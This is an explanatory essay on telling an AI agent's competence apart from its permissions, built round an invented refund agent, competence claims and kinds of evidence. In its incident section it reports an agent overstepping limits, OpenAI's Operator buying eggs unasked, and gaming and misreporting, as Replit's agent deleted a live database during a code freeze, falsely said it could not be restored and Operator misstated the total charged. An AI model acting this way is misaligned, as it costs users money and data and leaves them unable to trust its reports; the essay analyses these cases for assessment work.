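# Assessing whether an AI agent is competent at a task it is permitted to attempt

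## Permission, capability and competence

An AI agent is an AI model together with the instructions, tools and software that let it carry out a task in several steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes those steps as a loop. The model plans its next step, the surrounding software turns the plan into an action, the result goes back to the model as new input, and the loop repeats. Organisations already use agents to process documents, handle customers' queries and write production code. An agent doing this kind of work needs access to systems such as an order database or a payment service, so somebody has to give it permission. Competence assessment is the separate task of finding out whether the agent does the work well.

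An invented case makes the difference easy to see. A retailer sets up an agent to deal with refund requests. A customer writes in; the agent looks up the order, compares the request with the returns policy, and then pays the refund, refuses it or passes the request to a member of staff. It may pay refunds of up to $200 without asking anyone, and it receives 10,000 requests a month. (The retailer and all its figures are illustrative.)

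The $200 limit sets how much the agent is permitted to pay on each refund. It caps the loss on any one refund, and across the month's 10,000 requests it caps total payments at $2 million, though this isn't a forecast of what the agent will pay. It doesn't help customers who deserved a refund and didn't get one. The limit is also the same whether the agent gets 1% of requests wrong, which makes 100 bad outcomes a month, or 5%, which makes 500.

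### How an agent gets permission

The crudest way to delegate authority is to hand over a credential, such as a password, a key or a logged-in browser session. Whoever holds it can do whatever the account can do. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues call this impersonation in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation. Their example is a nightclub that admits people by personal secret code. If you tell a friend your code, she can get in without you. But you can't shut her out again without changing your code, and the club can't tell which of you came in.

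Delegation, as they use the term, fixes both defects. The owner passes on some or all of her permissions, can revoke that grant separately from any other, and can trace each use to the person who received it. The retailer would give the agent its own account with the payment service. That account could only issue refunds, and the retailer could close it without locking out its staff.

Limits then narrow the grant. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) lists rate limits, cost limits, approval gates and credential brokers among the parts of the harness, the software around the model. Credential brokers hold secrets so that the model doesn't have to. The retailer's $200 refund ceiling is a limit of this kind. If the payment software enforces it, a $201 refund fails whatever the model outputs.

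The narrowest grant is approval of a single action. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, strictly limits an approval to one exact effect in one exact state of the world, never a goal. Nobody can properly approve "Fix grades and notify everyone" under this rule, because it is a goal. Instead, the agent prepares a precise proposal, such as opening a make-up quiz for one named student between two stated times if the student has made no attempt yet. Software computes a digest of the proposal, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail changes, and a person approves that digest. In the slides' example, the approval works once and expires after 15 minutes. The software checks the conditions again just before it acts, and the approval is void if anything has changed.

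Such arrangements leave a record. Bucci and colleagues want logs to show who delegated which permissions, when and to whom, as well as the usual record of who did what. An investigator can use these logs to find the person responsible after money goes missing, but they don't show whether the work was done well. UT Austin makes the same point about the kernel, the core of an operating system, which enforces access rules on running programs but "cannot tell a right grade from a wrong one."

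Approval of a single action comes closest to an exception, because the approver sees the exact values and may catch a mistake. But this check relies on the approver's competence rather than the agent's. Bucci and colleagues also warn of "May I?" fatigue, in which a user who faces one request after another starts clicking OK without thinking.

### Two meanings of "capability", and some definitions

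The word "capability" has different meanings in computer security and AI evaluation. In security, a capability is a token or certificate that confers permission. The simplest kind is a random string of characters that authorises whoever holds it. In the UT Austin slides, for example, an approval is a capability with a narrow lifetime. In AI evaluation, a capability is something a system is able to do. An agent can therefore hold a security capability to move money but lack the capability, in the evaluation sense, to pick the right account. Zhu and Cai use both senses, recommending "capability-based permissions" in their abstract and cautioning a few pages later that a demonstration of capability does not establish how often a system succeeds. From here on, "capability" has only its evaluation sense.

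**Capability** is what an agent can do at least sometimes, under favourable conditions, so one success is enough to prove it. A common score, pass@k, likewise requires at least one success in k attempts at a task (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*). A stricter score requires all k attempts to succeed, and the same agent can do very well on the first score and poorly on the second.

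**Competence** is doing a stated task to a stated standard, often enough, across the transactions the agent will handle. An agent can meet some of these conditions and fail others. The refund agent might pay the right amounts but break the returns policy. It might do both correctly 90% of the time when the retailer needs 99%. Or it might reach 99% on tidy requests that hardly resemble what customers write.

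A **transaction** is one complete piece of work from request to outcome, and assessors count successes and failures by transaction. For the retailer, a transaction runs from the customer's first message to the payment, refusal or handover. If an agent reads the policy correctly and works out the right sum but refunds the wrong order, it has failed one transaction and earns no credit for the two correct steps.

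The **operational profile** is the list of the kinds of transaction that occur in use, with the share of each. Most of the retailer's requests might concern clothes that didn't fit, with a few about missing parcels and unwanted gifts. An agent that handles the clothes well and the gifts badly will look competent in October and much less competent in January, when more gifts are returned, even though the agent hasn't changed.

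The **configuration** is the exact version under assessment: model, instructions, tools, data sources, settings and safeguards. Zhu and Cai argue that results belong to the whole configured system, not to the model alone. Their example is SWE-agent, a coding agent whose developers found that redesigning the commands and feedback the model worked with materially changed what it could do. If the retailer rewrites the agent's instructions but keeps the same model, it still has a new configuration, and someone has to check whether the old result holds.

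Using a stronger model doesn't guarantee competence either. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a highly capable system can be unreliable, while a less capable one can be highly reliable within the range of work that suits it. For example, a weaker model that handles only simple returns may be a more competent refund agent than a stronger one.

### Four combinations

Permission and competence vary independently. Zhu and Cai observe that a model can reason well but have no authority to act, and that a weak model can have broad credentials. The refund agent could show all four combinations of permission and competence in the same afternoon, because both properties apply to a particular task, not to the agent as a whole.

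| | Permitted | Not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| **Competent** | Pays ordinary refunds under $200, nearly always correctly | Would judge a $350 refund just as well, but the limit blocks the payment |
| **Not competent** | May settle claims for missing parcels, and often gets them wrong | Can neither assess nor pay compensation for injury from a faulty product |

*Illustrative entries for the invented refund agent.*

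If an agent is competent but lacks permission, the retailer loses some staff time. If the agent got around the limit and paid the $350, that would be a breach even if the refund was correct. Permission without competence is the combination that calls for competence assessment, because harm can occur even when every access control works as designed. For example, an agent with a valid login could issue a refund under the limit and log it completely, but send the money to the wrong customer.

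Competence is a matter of degree, although the table divides it sharply in two. "Competent" means above a standard that a person chose, and an agent just below that standard differs little from one just above it. Permission looks more like a yes-or-no matter, though real incidents can be hard to classify that way too.

### Three incidents

Rabanser and colleagues describe three well-known failures as cases in which internal assessments had judged the system reasonably capable. The failures look less alike when permission is considered separately from competence.

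In October 2023, New York City announced a chatbot, built on Microsoft's AI service, to tell business owners about the city's rules. The following March, the technology newsroom The Markup reported in *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) that some of the chatbot's advice was illegal to follow. According to its answers, employers could take a share of workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. New York law forbids the first two, and the third in all but rare circumstances. The chatbot also gave the wrong minimum wage.

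The city had permitted the bot to answer these questions, and it answered them badly, so this is a case of permission without competence. However, the bot only answered questions, and under Reid and colleagues' definition a system without a loop of planning and acting is not an agent. It could cause harm only if a business owner took its advice. The reporters also chose their own questions, so their findings do not establish a failure rate. The case against the bot's competence rests on how basic its errors were. It got the minimum wage wrong, which is central to a service for employers.

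The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the city first responded by adding a notice to the bot's page telling visitors not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. When reporters asked the bot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes. The city later improved some answers and appeared to restrict the questions the bot would take. The bot stayed online until early 2026, when a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and the city took it down, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

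The second incident concerns Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser by reading the screen and moving a cursor. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), the columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator needed his logins for grocery services to search, and he didn't think at the time about the credit cards saved in those accounts. While he was away from the computer, Operator bought a carton for $13.19 on Instacart, and delivery, tip and fees brought the charge to $31.43. Operator told him the total was $19.68.

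Fowler's accounts allowed Operator to buy eggs, but Fowler's instructions and OpenAI's policy did not. Fowler had asked only for a search, and the policy required Operator to get the user's confirmation before completing a purchase. OpenAI conceded that it had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. In the terms of Bucci and colleagues, Fowler's login was closer to impersonation than to delegation, since it did not restrict Operator to looking without buying.

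OpenAI had measured this kind of failure before Fowler encountered it. Its *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a test of 607 tasks involving risky actions such as purchases and emails. On average, the model requested confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it and went ahead without it in about one in twelve. The missing confirmation was thus a known weakness of a safeguard that depended on the model's own behaviour. For the successor model that May, OpenAI (2025) reported 94% overall and 100% for the financial transactions in the test set. It did not say how many of those transactions there were, so the 100% is hard to interpret.

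The third incident, in July 2025, was the most destructive. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an application with an agent made by Replit. He had declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing, but the agent deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he did.

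The agent's instructions forbade it to touch anything, and SaaStr counts eleven separate warnings in capital letters. Its credentials nevertheless gave it full access, because development work and live data shared one database. Lemkin had never imagined that they did, so he had not consciously granted that access. As the UT Austin slides put it, "the freeze was words; the credentials were real." Whether the deletion was permitted depends on whether the instructions or the credentials define the agent's permission. The agent's explanation of its conduct, which included a claim to have panicked, is poor evidence of the cause because the same system had just been wrong about the backup.

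Replit's main remedy changed the agent's permissions. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can now read production data through a read-only copy but cannot modify the production database itself. A command to delete that database should therefore fail even if the agent's judgement is bad. The remedy still depends partly on the agent's competence, because changes it makes to the structure of the development database carry over to the production database when the user publishes. To improve the agent's competence, Replit also gave it access to documentation on restoring data, which SaaStr hoped would prevent a repeat of the false claim about recovery.

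The Operator and Replit incidents don't fit neatly into any cell because permission comes from several sources (credentials, access rules, spending limits and instructions), and these can conflict. If a rule exists only as an instruction to the model, following it is part of the agent's competence, and an assessor has to measure how often the agent does so. The model's behaviour hardly matters when separate software enforces the rule. For the refund agent, the instruction "never refund an order under fraud review" belongs in the competence assessment, while the $200 ceiling in the payment software needs an ordinary software test.

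### Does permission imply that someone judged the agent fit?

A sceptic could say that permission and competence are not separate, because companies don't give out payment accounts at random. If the retailer lets an agent pay refunds, somebody there must have thought it could do the job, so the permission is itself a sign of competence.

A permission indicates competence when it was granted on evidence of competence. Bucci and colleagues mention an access policy that grants a permission only on proof that the recipient has passed a training course, and hospitals base a surgeon's privileges on a review of competence. Anyone who sees such a permission can infer that the check took place, but the permission is only as informative as the check. If an agent passed under an earlier configuration and on an easier mix of requests, the result may be weak evidence of its competence today.

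The inference fails without that condition. Lemkin and Fowler each unknowingly gave an agent access, so they could not have based that access on a judgement of the agent's fitness. Permission can also grow without anyone deciding that it should. Bucci and colleagues describe a cautious user who grants an agent very little authority, approves its requests one at a time, gets tired of the interruptions and finally grants it wide authority without ever checking how well it has done.

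New York is a harder case, because officials there clearly did form a view. At a panel in March 2024, Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, claimed that the bot had already "garnered trust", and a partner at the firm that worked on it with his office recalled that the question in every conversation had been "How do we get to yes?" Neither remark mentions a test, at least as The Markup quotes them. In NYU's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*, professor Julia Stoyanovich accused the city of "rolling out software that is unproven without oversight." People can sincerely believe that a system is fit, and permit its use on that basis, without having evidence that would persuade an outsider.

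OpenAI's release of Operator is the sceptic's best example, because evidence did shape what the agent was permitted to do. OpenAI tested Operator before release, published the results, confined the first version to a limited group of users and barred it from buying or selling stocks. But a user who wanted to know whether Operator might spend money unasked could have learned this only from the 92% test result, not from the release itself.

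If the retailer's finance manager set the $200 refund limit because the company could stand to lose that much on a bad refund, the limit reflects a tolerance for loss and doesn't show how often bad refunds happen. If the manager set it after comparing the agent's decisions with those of experienced staff on past requests, that comparison is evidence of competence, and an assessor should ask to see it.

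## Stating what the agent must be able to do

The retailer needs a competence claim, a statement precise enough that some test result would show it to be false. "Can it handle refunds?" is too loose a question to test. A vendor who has seen one good demonstration and a sceptic who has seen one bad payment can give opposite answers, and no later result would force either to back down.

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives a good example of how to state what an agent must be able to do. It describes a hypothetical customer-support service built on a language model. The service reads a summary of the customer's account and the company's policies, answers billing questions and recommends when to involve a person, but it can't change the account. Zhao says the company should accept this version of the service for billing disputes only if the 95%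 upper confidence bound on its rate of serious failures is below 2.5%. The decision holds for a stated group of customers, for a stated period, and only while changes stay within stated limits.

The 2.5% is hypothetical, and Zhao did not test a real service. The claim is useful because it has separate parts that the retailer can copy.

### The parts of the claim

A claim about refunds has to specify which customers it covers, because the same system can work well for one group and badly for another. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. Users who sent it nine easier questions for every hard one would get correct answers about 87% of the time, compared with about 59% if the ratio were reversed. The retailer might limit its claim to US customers who write in English about an online order.

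The claim also has to cover requests that the agent shouldn't settle. The refund agent often gets missing-parcel claims wrong, so the retailer could decide that staff will settle those. The agent must then recognise a missing-parcel claim when it receives one. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft with several authors from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, counts a claim about an agent as false if the agent carries on after a request has taken it outside its assessed domain.

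The retailer must next define a transaction. In Zhao's example, a transaction is one conversation, which starts with a new billing dispute and ends when the customer gets an adequate answer, the service recommends speaking to a person, the customer gives up, or the exchange reaches a preset limit. The retailer needs a rule for scoring each ending. If it left out customers who give up, an agent could improve its score by frustrating customers until they quit. The retailer also needs a rule for repeat contacts. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses a refund on Monday and grants it on Thursday after a complaint. If the retailer counts these as two transactions, it records one failure and one success, but if it counts them as one, it has to decide whether a refund that took two attempts is good enough.

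A failure is a transaction in which the agent didn't provide the required service. The refund agent fails if it refuses a refund the policy allows, grants one the policy forbids, or pays the wrong amount or the wrong person. Zhao leaves full agents to later work, but notes that they can cause unacceptable side effects even when the final response looks correct. The refund agent would therefore also fail if it paid the right refund but cancelled the customer's other order.

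Two assessors who apply the definition should get the same count. If the policy allows nothing and the agent pays $60, one assessor could record a wrong amount and the other a wrong decision. The retailer can choose either classification, but it has to choose before testing starts, especially if one counts as more serious.

Zhao's claim covers only failures of severity 3 or higher, such as materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account details, or a false report that the dispute is resolved. A service could therefore meet the 2.5% limit and still irritate a tenth of its customers in smaller ways. The retailer could use three grades:

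| Grade | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Blemish | Right outcome, curt or clumsy message | Goes on record but is not a failure |
| Ordinary failure | Refuses a refund that the policy allows, or grants one that it forbids | Counts towards the overall failure rate |
| Serious failure | Pays the wrong person, gets the amount of a valid refund wrong, or reports a payment that it never made | Counts towards the overall rate and the serious rate |

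*Illustrative grades for the invented refund agent.*

Handing over to a human is the hardest outcome to score. Counting every handover as a success gives a perfect record to an agent that passes on all 10,000 requests and saves the retailer nothing, while counting every handover as a failure leads the retailer to favour agents that guess. Zhao describes research in which models tuned to follow instructions were right more often than other models, but also avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. A retailer should want the refund agent to signal uncertainty in some of the cases where it would otherwise give a plausible wrong answer.

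A workable rule is to count a handover as a success when the policy calls for one, as with refunds over $200, and to set a separate limit on the share of requests the agent hands over. To assess the quality of a handover, Hsu and colleagues would measure whether the agent asks for help at the right moments, how much information reaches the person, and what the agent does while it waits. If a customer has to explain everything again to someone who can't see the order, the agent hasn't completed the handover properly.

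The claim then has to identify the configuration. Hsu and colleagues would also record the agent's credentials and a named owner responsible for the system. Zhao assigns separate version numbers to the scoring rules and the grader (the person or program that applies them). If the retailer switches to a stricter grader, the measured failure rate will rise even though the agent hasn't changed.

Zhao's claim contains two percentages that are easy to confuse. The 2.5% is the threshold, the highest rate of serious failures that the company will tolerate. The 95% is the confidence level, which sets how strong the evidence must be. Zhao illustrates the difference with a hypothetical result in which the estimated failure rate is 1.8% and the upper confidence bound is 2.9%. This bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with the results. If the true rate were above 2.9%, fewer than one test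 in twenty would turn out this well.

The estimate in this example is below 2.5%, but the bound isn't, so the company shouldn't accept the service. This doesn't prove that the service fails too often, and more trials might bring the bound down. A test can support a claim, refute it or leave it open. If the refund agent failed 60 of 200 representative trials, that would be enough to reject a claimed failure rate of 5%.

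Finally, the claim needs an expiry date. Zhao wants a review date and a list of changes that would trigger an earlier review, including changes to the service, the users or the scoring. Hsu and colleagues have a similar list and suggest a stricter alternative, in which the claim expires after a fixed number of days unless someone renews it using new information. The retailer's claim, if based on October's requests, should expire before the January gift returns, unless the tests included enough gift returns.

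### The MLCommons ladder

Writing a claim like this takes work, and a buyer may hope that an industry body has already written one. In 2025 MLCommons and several partners held the Agentic Reliability Evaluation Summit, which 34 organisations attended. They considered what evaluations you would need before launching an agent that could place an order or issue a refund, a question close to the retailer's. MLCommons then announced a joint effort to develop an open standard, with contributors from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others.

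In a May 2025 press release, MLCommons (2025) said it hoped to announce proof-of-concept benchmarks for agents later that year. In December, McGregor, Nathani and colleagues (2025) set out a prototype framework in *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1*. The ladder rates a product on one task at a time, and each level is a separate claim about the product. Except for the R0 entry, the scenarios below are the paper's examples for an airline's booking agent.

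| Level | Claim | What a passing agent does |
|---|---|---|
| R0 Research grade | It may be capable of the task | Does well on a research benchmark |
| R1 Capable | It does the task correctly in usual circumstances | Books London Heathrow when asked, not Paris |
| R2 Bounded | It keeps to its supported tasks | Declines to book concert tickets |
| R3a Confidential | It protects private information | Gives no hint of which flight a customer's ex-girlfriend is on |
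| R3b Controlled | It acts at the user's direction | Asks before charging a stored card |
| R3c Robust | It copes with unusual circumstances | Asks which Portland the customer means |
| R4 Secure | It resists attack and misuse | Ignores an order to sell first-class tickets for $1 |
| R5 Reliable | It is consistent and helpful | Gives the true reason for a high fare |

A product starts at R0, where the evidence comes from research benchmarks, which scientists build to study or improve models. McGregor and colleagues trust bad results on these benchmarks more than good ones, because an agent may pass by exploiting a quirk of the test. R1 therefore requires a new benchmark built to inform buyers. MLCommons judges whether performance on the research benchmark is good enough to justify building one, and the paper gives no pass mark. After that, a product becomes eligible for each level by meeting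 the reliability thresholds of the level below, except that testers may examine the three R3 claims in parallel.

No task had moved from R0 to R1 when the ladder was published. McGregor and colleagues considered whether agents could pass four runs in a row at airline booking, retail orders and mobile phone support, and judged that performance fell short on all three. The retail benchmark is close to the refund agent's work, since simulated customers cancel, return and exchange goods and the agent has to follow the store's policy. They thought performance might be good enough on a fourth task, running a simulated vending machine business, and wanted to examine it more closely.

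They also expected agents to cross the line before long, so these findings are weak evidence about agents released since. MLCommons has published a revised copy of the paper, but it is still V0.1 with the same date and reports the same position. In October 2026, *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) still described the ladder as a prototype.

The order of the levels makes sense as a way to save effort. A buyer has little reason to care whether an agent is secure if it can't do the job, so McGregor and colleagues test capability first. They put boundaries next because nobody can vouch for an agent's behaviour on unlisted tasks. Security comes late because, they argue, agents that aren't robust, confidential or bounded usually can't resist attack either. Their argument is plausible, but no task is above R0, so there are no results from the ladder to check it against.

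The ladder is much less convincing as an order of importance, because using it that way means assuming that nobody deploys an agent before finding out whether it is capable. Lemkin never meant to give Replit's agent access to live data, and once it had that access, its failure to obey the freeze mattered much more than its skill at coding. A bad refund agent can reveal a customer's address on its first day, and it will meet fraudsters in its first week. The retailer therefore needs evidence for the R4 claim before launch, no matter how late that claim comes in the ladder.

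Naik and colleagues contrast staged models, which set fixed requirements for each level, with models in which each capability develops through its own steps. The ladder is mostly staged, but the retailer would do better to treat the claims as a checklist and test several at once.

A single level also hides how an agent scored on each property. MLCommons illustrates the ladder with fictional scores for BodegaBot, an agent that orders stock for small shops. It gets 90% for capable, 95% for bounded, 84% for controlled and 23% for robust, with the confidentiality result still pending. An "R2" would give BodegaBot the same rating as a product that handled strange situations well but ignored its user. It would also hide the 90% for capable, which might be good enough for one shop but ruinous for another.

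Levels may depend heavily on which evidence the assessors saw. Naik and colleagues had language models rate the engineering of 30 public agent projects on a different, eight-level scale. When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when the evidence changed.

Hsu and colleagues treat a ladder result as one input to a claim about a particular deployment, never as a substitute for that claim. McGregor and colleagues similarly see the benchmark as a way to narrow the choice to a few products. The buyer then runs acceptance tests on those products to estimate how often an agent will fail in use.

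### Deriving a threshold from costs

With Zhao's number hypothetical and no pass marks in the ladder, the retailer has to work out its own threshold. Suppose that the agent settles 80% of requests, saving $5 of staff time on each, and hands over the other 20%, saving nothing. The average saving is $4 per transaction. Suppose also that a failure costs $80 on average, counting money lost, staff time to put things right and customers who don't come back. (These figures and all the others for the retailer are illustrative.) If *p* is the failure rate, the retailer's gain per transaction in dollars is

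gain = 4 − 80*p*

The gain is zero when the failure rate *p* is 4/80, or 5%. At that rate, automating a month's 10,000 requests saves $40,000, and the 500 failures cost $40,000. At a failure rate of 2%, the retailer would gain $24,000 a month. At 10%, the rate implied by BodegaBot's fictional score for "capable", it would lose $40,000 a month.

The claim needs a ceiling on handovers. If the agent handed over 40% of requests, the average saving would drop to $3 and the break-even rate to 3.75%, so the agent could stay under 5% and still lose money.

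At a 5% failure rate, automating refunds would only break even. The retailer requires the upper confidence bound to be below 5%, so the agent's estimated failure rate has to be lower still, which leaves some room for profit.

The $80 average also depends on the mix of failures. It could come from ordinary failures that cost $60 and serious ones that cost $160, with one failure in five serious. If half the failures were serious, the average would rise to $110, and an agent with the same 5% failure rate would lose $1.50 on every transaction. A second limit, allowing serious failures on at most 1% of transactions, prevents this. The failures of an agent exactly at both limits cost the retailer 4% × $60 plus 1% × $160, or $4 per transaction, which cancels the saving.

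The other reason for a separate limit is to protect customers. When the agent sends a customer's refund to a stranger, she goes without the money until somebody fixes the mistake, and the savings on other people's refunds don't help her. If the retailer judges the agent only by average cost, it accepts her loss whenever its own savings are large enough.

Agents can also get the main result right and still do something unacceptable. Researchers ran ShellBench, a benchmark of everyday personal tasks, on agents using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. About 10% of attempts with a broadly correct result still broke at least one safety requirement, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report. On one task, the agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases. One task doesn't give a rate for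 payments in general, but the retailer would call these kinds of failure serious.

The arithmetic doesn't produce the 1%, which is a judgement about what customers should have to put up with. It would still allow nearly 100 serious failures a month, and plenty of retailers would find that far too many. A stricter limit takes more trials to check. With 1%, the retailer's claim is:

> For US customers who write in English about an online order, version 1.3 of the refund agent fails in fewer than 5% of transactions and fails seriously in fewer than 1%. The 95% upper confidence bound for each rate is below its limit. The agent hands over no more than 20% of requests. This claim expires after six months, or earlier if the agent, the returns policy or the mix of requests changes materially.

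### Human workers as the standard

Many managers would skip the cost calculation and ask that the agent do at least as well as the staff it replaces. This is reasonable, since the retailer already tolerates its employees' mistakes.

It also exposes a gap in the break-even figure, which counts every agent failure as an added cost, as if staff made no mistakes. Suppose staff get 2% of refunds wrong, at the same average cost. Only the agent's failures beyond that 2% then count against the $4 saving, so the agent breaks even at 7%, five percentage points above the staff rate. The retailer's 5% limit is therefore cautious, and requiring the agent to match the staff would be stricter still, at 2%. The choice between 2% and 7% depends on whether the retailer may accept more failures in exchange for lower costs, which no test can settle.

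The retailer would first have to find out how often its staff fail, which it probably doesn't know. Complaints are a poor guide because customers who receive too much money seldom report it. A fair comparison would give staff and the agent the same requests and have graders apply the same rules without knowing who handled which. Even then, the graders would miss some errors. Zhao notes that human raters disagree, and describes a study in which people overlooked some of the models' wrong answers, particularly on difficult questions.

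The choice of staff for the comparison also matters, because a new starter, an average employee and the most experienced person on the team will have different failure rates. Once the agent is running, staff also get the cases it hands over, which are likely to be the harder ones. This alone may raise their failure rate, making the agent look better by comparison without having improved.

Equal averages can also hide very different patterns of failure. An employee who misreads a clause in the returns policy gets their own cases wrong until a colleague notices, whereas an agent that misreads it may get every such case wrong across thousands of requests. McGregor and colleagues report that the best models beat a human baseline in some runs of the vending machine benchmark, but that results varied enormously and many failures began with minor misunderstandings. A shop owner who saw only the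 good runs would overestimate how reliable the agent is.

And the staff may not be good enough. If they send 3% of refunds to the wrong person or in the wrong amount, an agent that matches them exceeds the retailer's 1% limit. The retailer can reasonably use its staff's record to set the overall limit, but it should keep the limit on serious failures at 1% regardless of that record.

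## Which evidence shows competence

A vendor who wants the retailer's contract will bring material such as a list of the agent's skills, a benchmark score, a security certificate and a live demonstration. Most of it may well be true, but the retailer has to judge how well each item supports the claim that the agent fails in fewer than 5% of transactions and fails seriously in fewer than 1%.

One way to judge a piece of evidence is to ask how much more often a good agent would produce it than a bad one. Suppose one agent fails in 3% of transactions and another in 20%. (These figures are illustrative, like the others for the retailer.) Both vendors can write "processes refunds" on a web page, so the phrase doesn't help anyone choose between them. In a demonstration on one typical request, the good agent succeeds 97% of the time and the bad one 80%, so a success is only 1.2 times as likely from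 the good agent. Twenty successes on twenty typical requests are about 47 times as likely from the good agent, if one result doesn't affect the next.

The table ranks the usual kinds of evidence on this basis, weakest first.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Granted credential | Somebody gave the agent access | Whether anybody checked its work first |
| Declared skill | What the maker offers it for | Whether it succeeds |
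| Documentation | How the maker intends it to work | Whether it works that way |
| Signed attestation | Who made a statement, and that nobody has altered it since | Whether the statement is true |
| General benchmark score | How it did on other tasks | How it does on refunds |
| Examination pass | It can answer questions about the work | Whether it can do the work |
| Demonstration | It can do the task at least once | How often it fails |
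| Repeated runs on the task | How often it failed on those requests | Whether the vendor chose easy requests or left out bad runs |
| Independent test | The same, without the vendor choosing or grading | Whether the requests resemble the retailer's |
| Audited record of real work | How often it failed with real customers | Whether the configuration and the mix of requests are still the same |

The order is only a rough guide, since 2,000 well-documented runs by a vendor can be stronger evidence than 20 by an independent tester. The signed attestation is especially hard to rank because its value depends on the statement it contains.

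### Declared skills

Agents already publish lists of their skills for other agents to read. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines a common format for exchanging messages and tasks between agents. Each agent has an "agent card", a file that gives its name, version, address and skills. According to the A2A Project's *Agent Discovery*, other agents read the card to decide whether the agent is suitable for a given task. A shopping assistant could use these cards to look for an agent that handles refunds.

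The specification defines the card as a "self-describing manifest", so its contents are the provider's own account. Each skill needs an identifier, a name, a description and keywords. The specification describes skills as "largely a descriptive concept" representing behaviours the agent is "likely to succeed at", but doesn't quantify "likely". Neither the card nor the skill entry has a standard field for a failure rate or a test result, and their definitions don't require anyone to check a skill before publishing it. The card must include an entry called "capabilities", but this covers protocol features, such as whether the agent can stream its responses.

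A2A also relies on the agent to report whether its work succeeded. The agent that did the task sends the status "completed", which the specification defines as having finished successfully. If the refund agent pays the wrong customer and doesn't detect the mistake, it will probably report the task as completed. A vendor's total of completed tasks therefore shows only how often the agent reported success.

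The card is still useful, because the retailer has to know what an agent is for before testing it, and a specific description gives the tester something to refute. Documentation helps in the same way. If the manual covers payment timeouts, the tester can make a payment time out and see whether the agent behaves as described.

### What a signature proves

A provider can sign its card with a private cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the contents came from the holder of the private key and that nobody has changed them. AG2's *Card Signing*, a guide for developers, explains that someone who tampered with an unsigned card could send requests to a different server, remove a login requirement or advertise abilities that the agent doesn't have.

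According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, A2A providers may sign their cards, and clients should verify any signature they find. The client must also decide which signers it accepts.

Suppose the vendor signs the statement "handles refunds with 99% accuracy". The retailer can then show that the vendor made this claim, which may be useful in a dispute, and a vendor that expects to answer for a statement may word it more carefully. But the signature would still be valid if the true figure were 70%, so it doesn't prove that the claim is true. The Agentic AI Foundation also warns developers to treat the card as untrusted input, partly because its text goes into a model's context, where it could influence what the model does.

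The same reasoning applies when the signer is a testing firm. If the firm signs a report that version 1.3 failed on 11 of 500 refund requests, the signature shows that the report came from the firm. The report's accuracy depends on which requests the firm used and how it graded them. An assessor should therefore rank a signed attestation by its contents, which may be a test report or only a slogan.

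### Examination passes and benchmark scores

Language models have passed medical licensing examinations, which many people took as a sign that they were nearly ready to practise. *Passing is not entrusting* (Nica, Istrate and Povoa, 2026) rejects that inference for both models and doctors. A pass shows how a candidate did on a particular set of questions, and a model may have seen similar questions in training. An intensive care doctor has to decide quickly, on incomplete information that keeps changing, and sometimes can't undo the result.

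In a randomised trial, access to a language model did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model on its own did better than doctors with or without access to it. A model's high score on its own may also fail to carry over when it works with tools. For example, the refund agent could answer 50 questions about the returns policy correctly and still look up the wrong order.

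The best reply is that examinations have some predictive value. Few patients would choose a surgeon who had failed anatomy, and Nica and colleagues themselves regard supervised knowledge examinations as an essential part of certification, because doctors need to recall that knowledge at the bedside without looking it up. This reply is right, so the remaining question is how much a pass should change the assessor's judgement.

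Suppose 20 of the 100 refund agents on the market meet the retailer's standard. All 100 take a quiz on the returns policy, and 19 of the 20 good agents pass, but so do 40 of the 80 others. A retailer that picks at random from the 59 that passed has a 32% chance of getting a good agent, up from 20%. Only one of the 41 that failed is good. In this example, a pass is weak evidence of competence and a failure is strong evidence against it, so the quiz is an easy way to shorten a list of candidates. If the quiz questions leaked into training data and 76 of the 80 other agents passed too, both groups would have a 95% pass rate and the results would not help the retailer distinguish them.

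Passing an exam probably predicts less about a model's competence than about a doctor's. Doctors who pass have usually spent years treating patients under supervision, so their knowledge tends to come with other skills. Agents have what Reid and colleagues call "jagged" capability profiles, meaning they are much better in some domains than others. A model's knowledge of policy is therefore a poor guide to how well it will handle payments.

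General benchmark scores have this problem more severely because their tasks are even less like the retailer's, and some benchmarks also have faulty tasks or grading. Mehta (2025), cited by Naik and colleagues, tested how well accuracy tracks readiness by comparing agents' scores with readiness ratings from 15 people who lead deployments in companies. Accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.41 with the ratings, while the CLEAR framework's composite score, which also covers cost, speed, reliability and assurance, reached 0.83. Squaring these correlations shows that accuracy accounts for about 17% of the variation in the ratings and the composite for about 69%. But the ratings were opinions, not counts of failures, so the composite may only be better at predicting what managers like.

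### Watching the agent work

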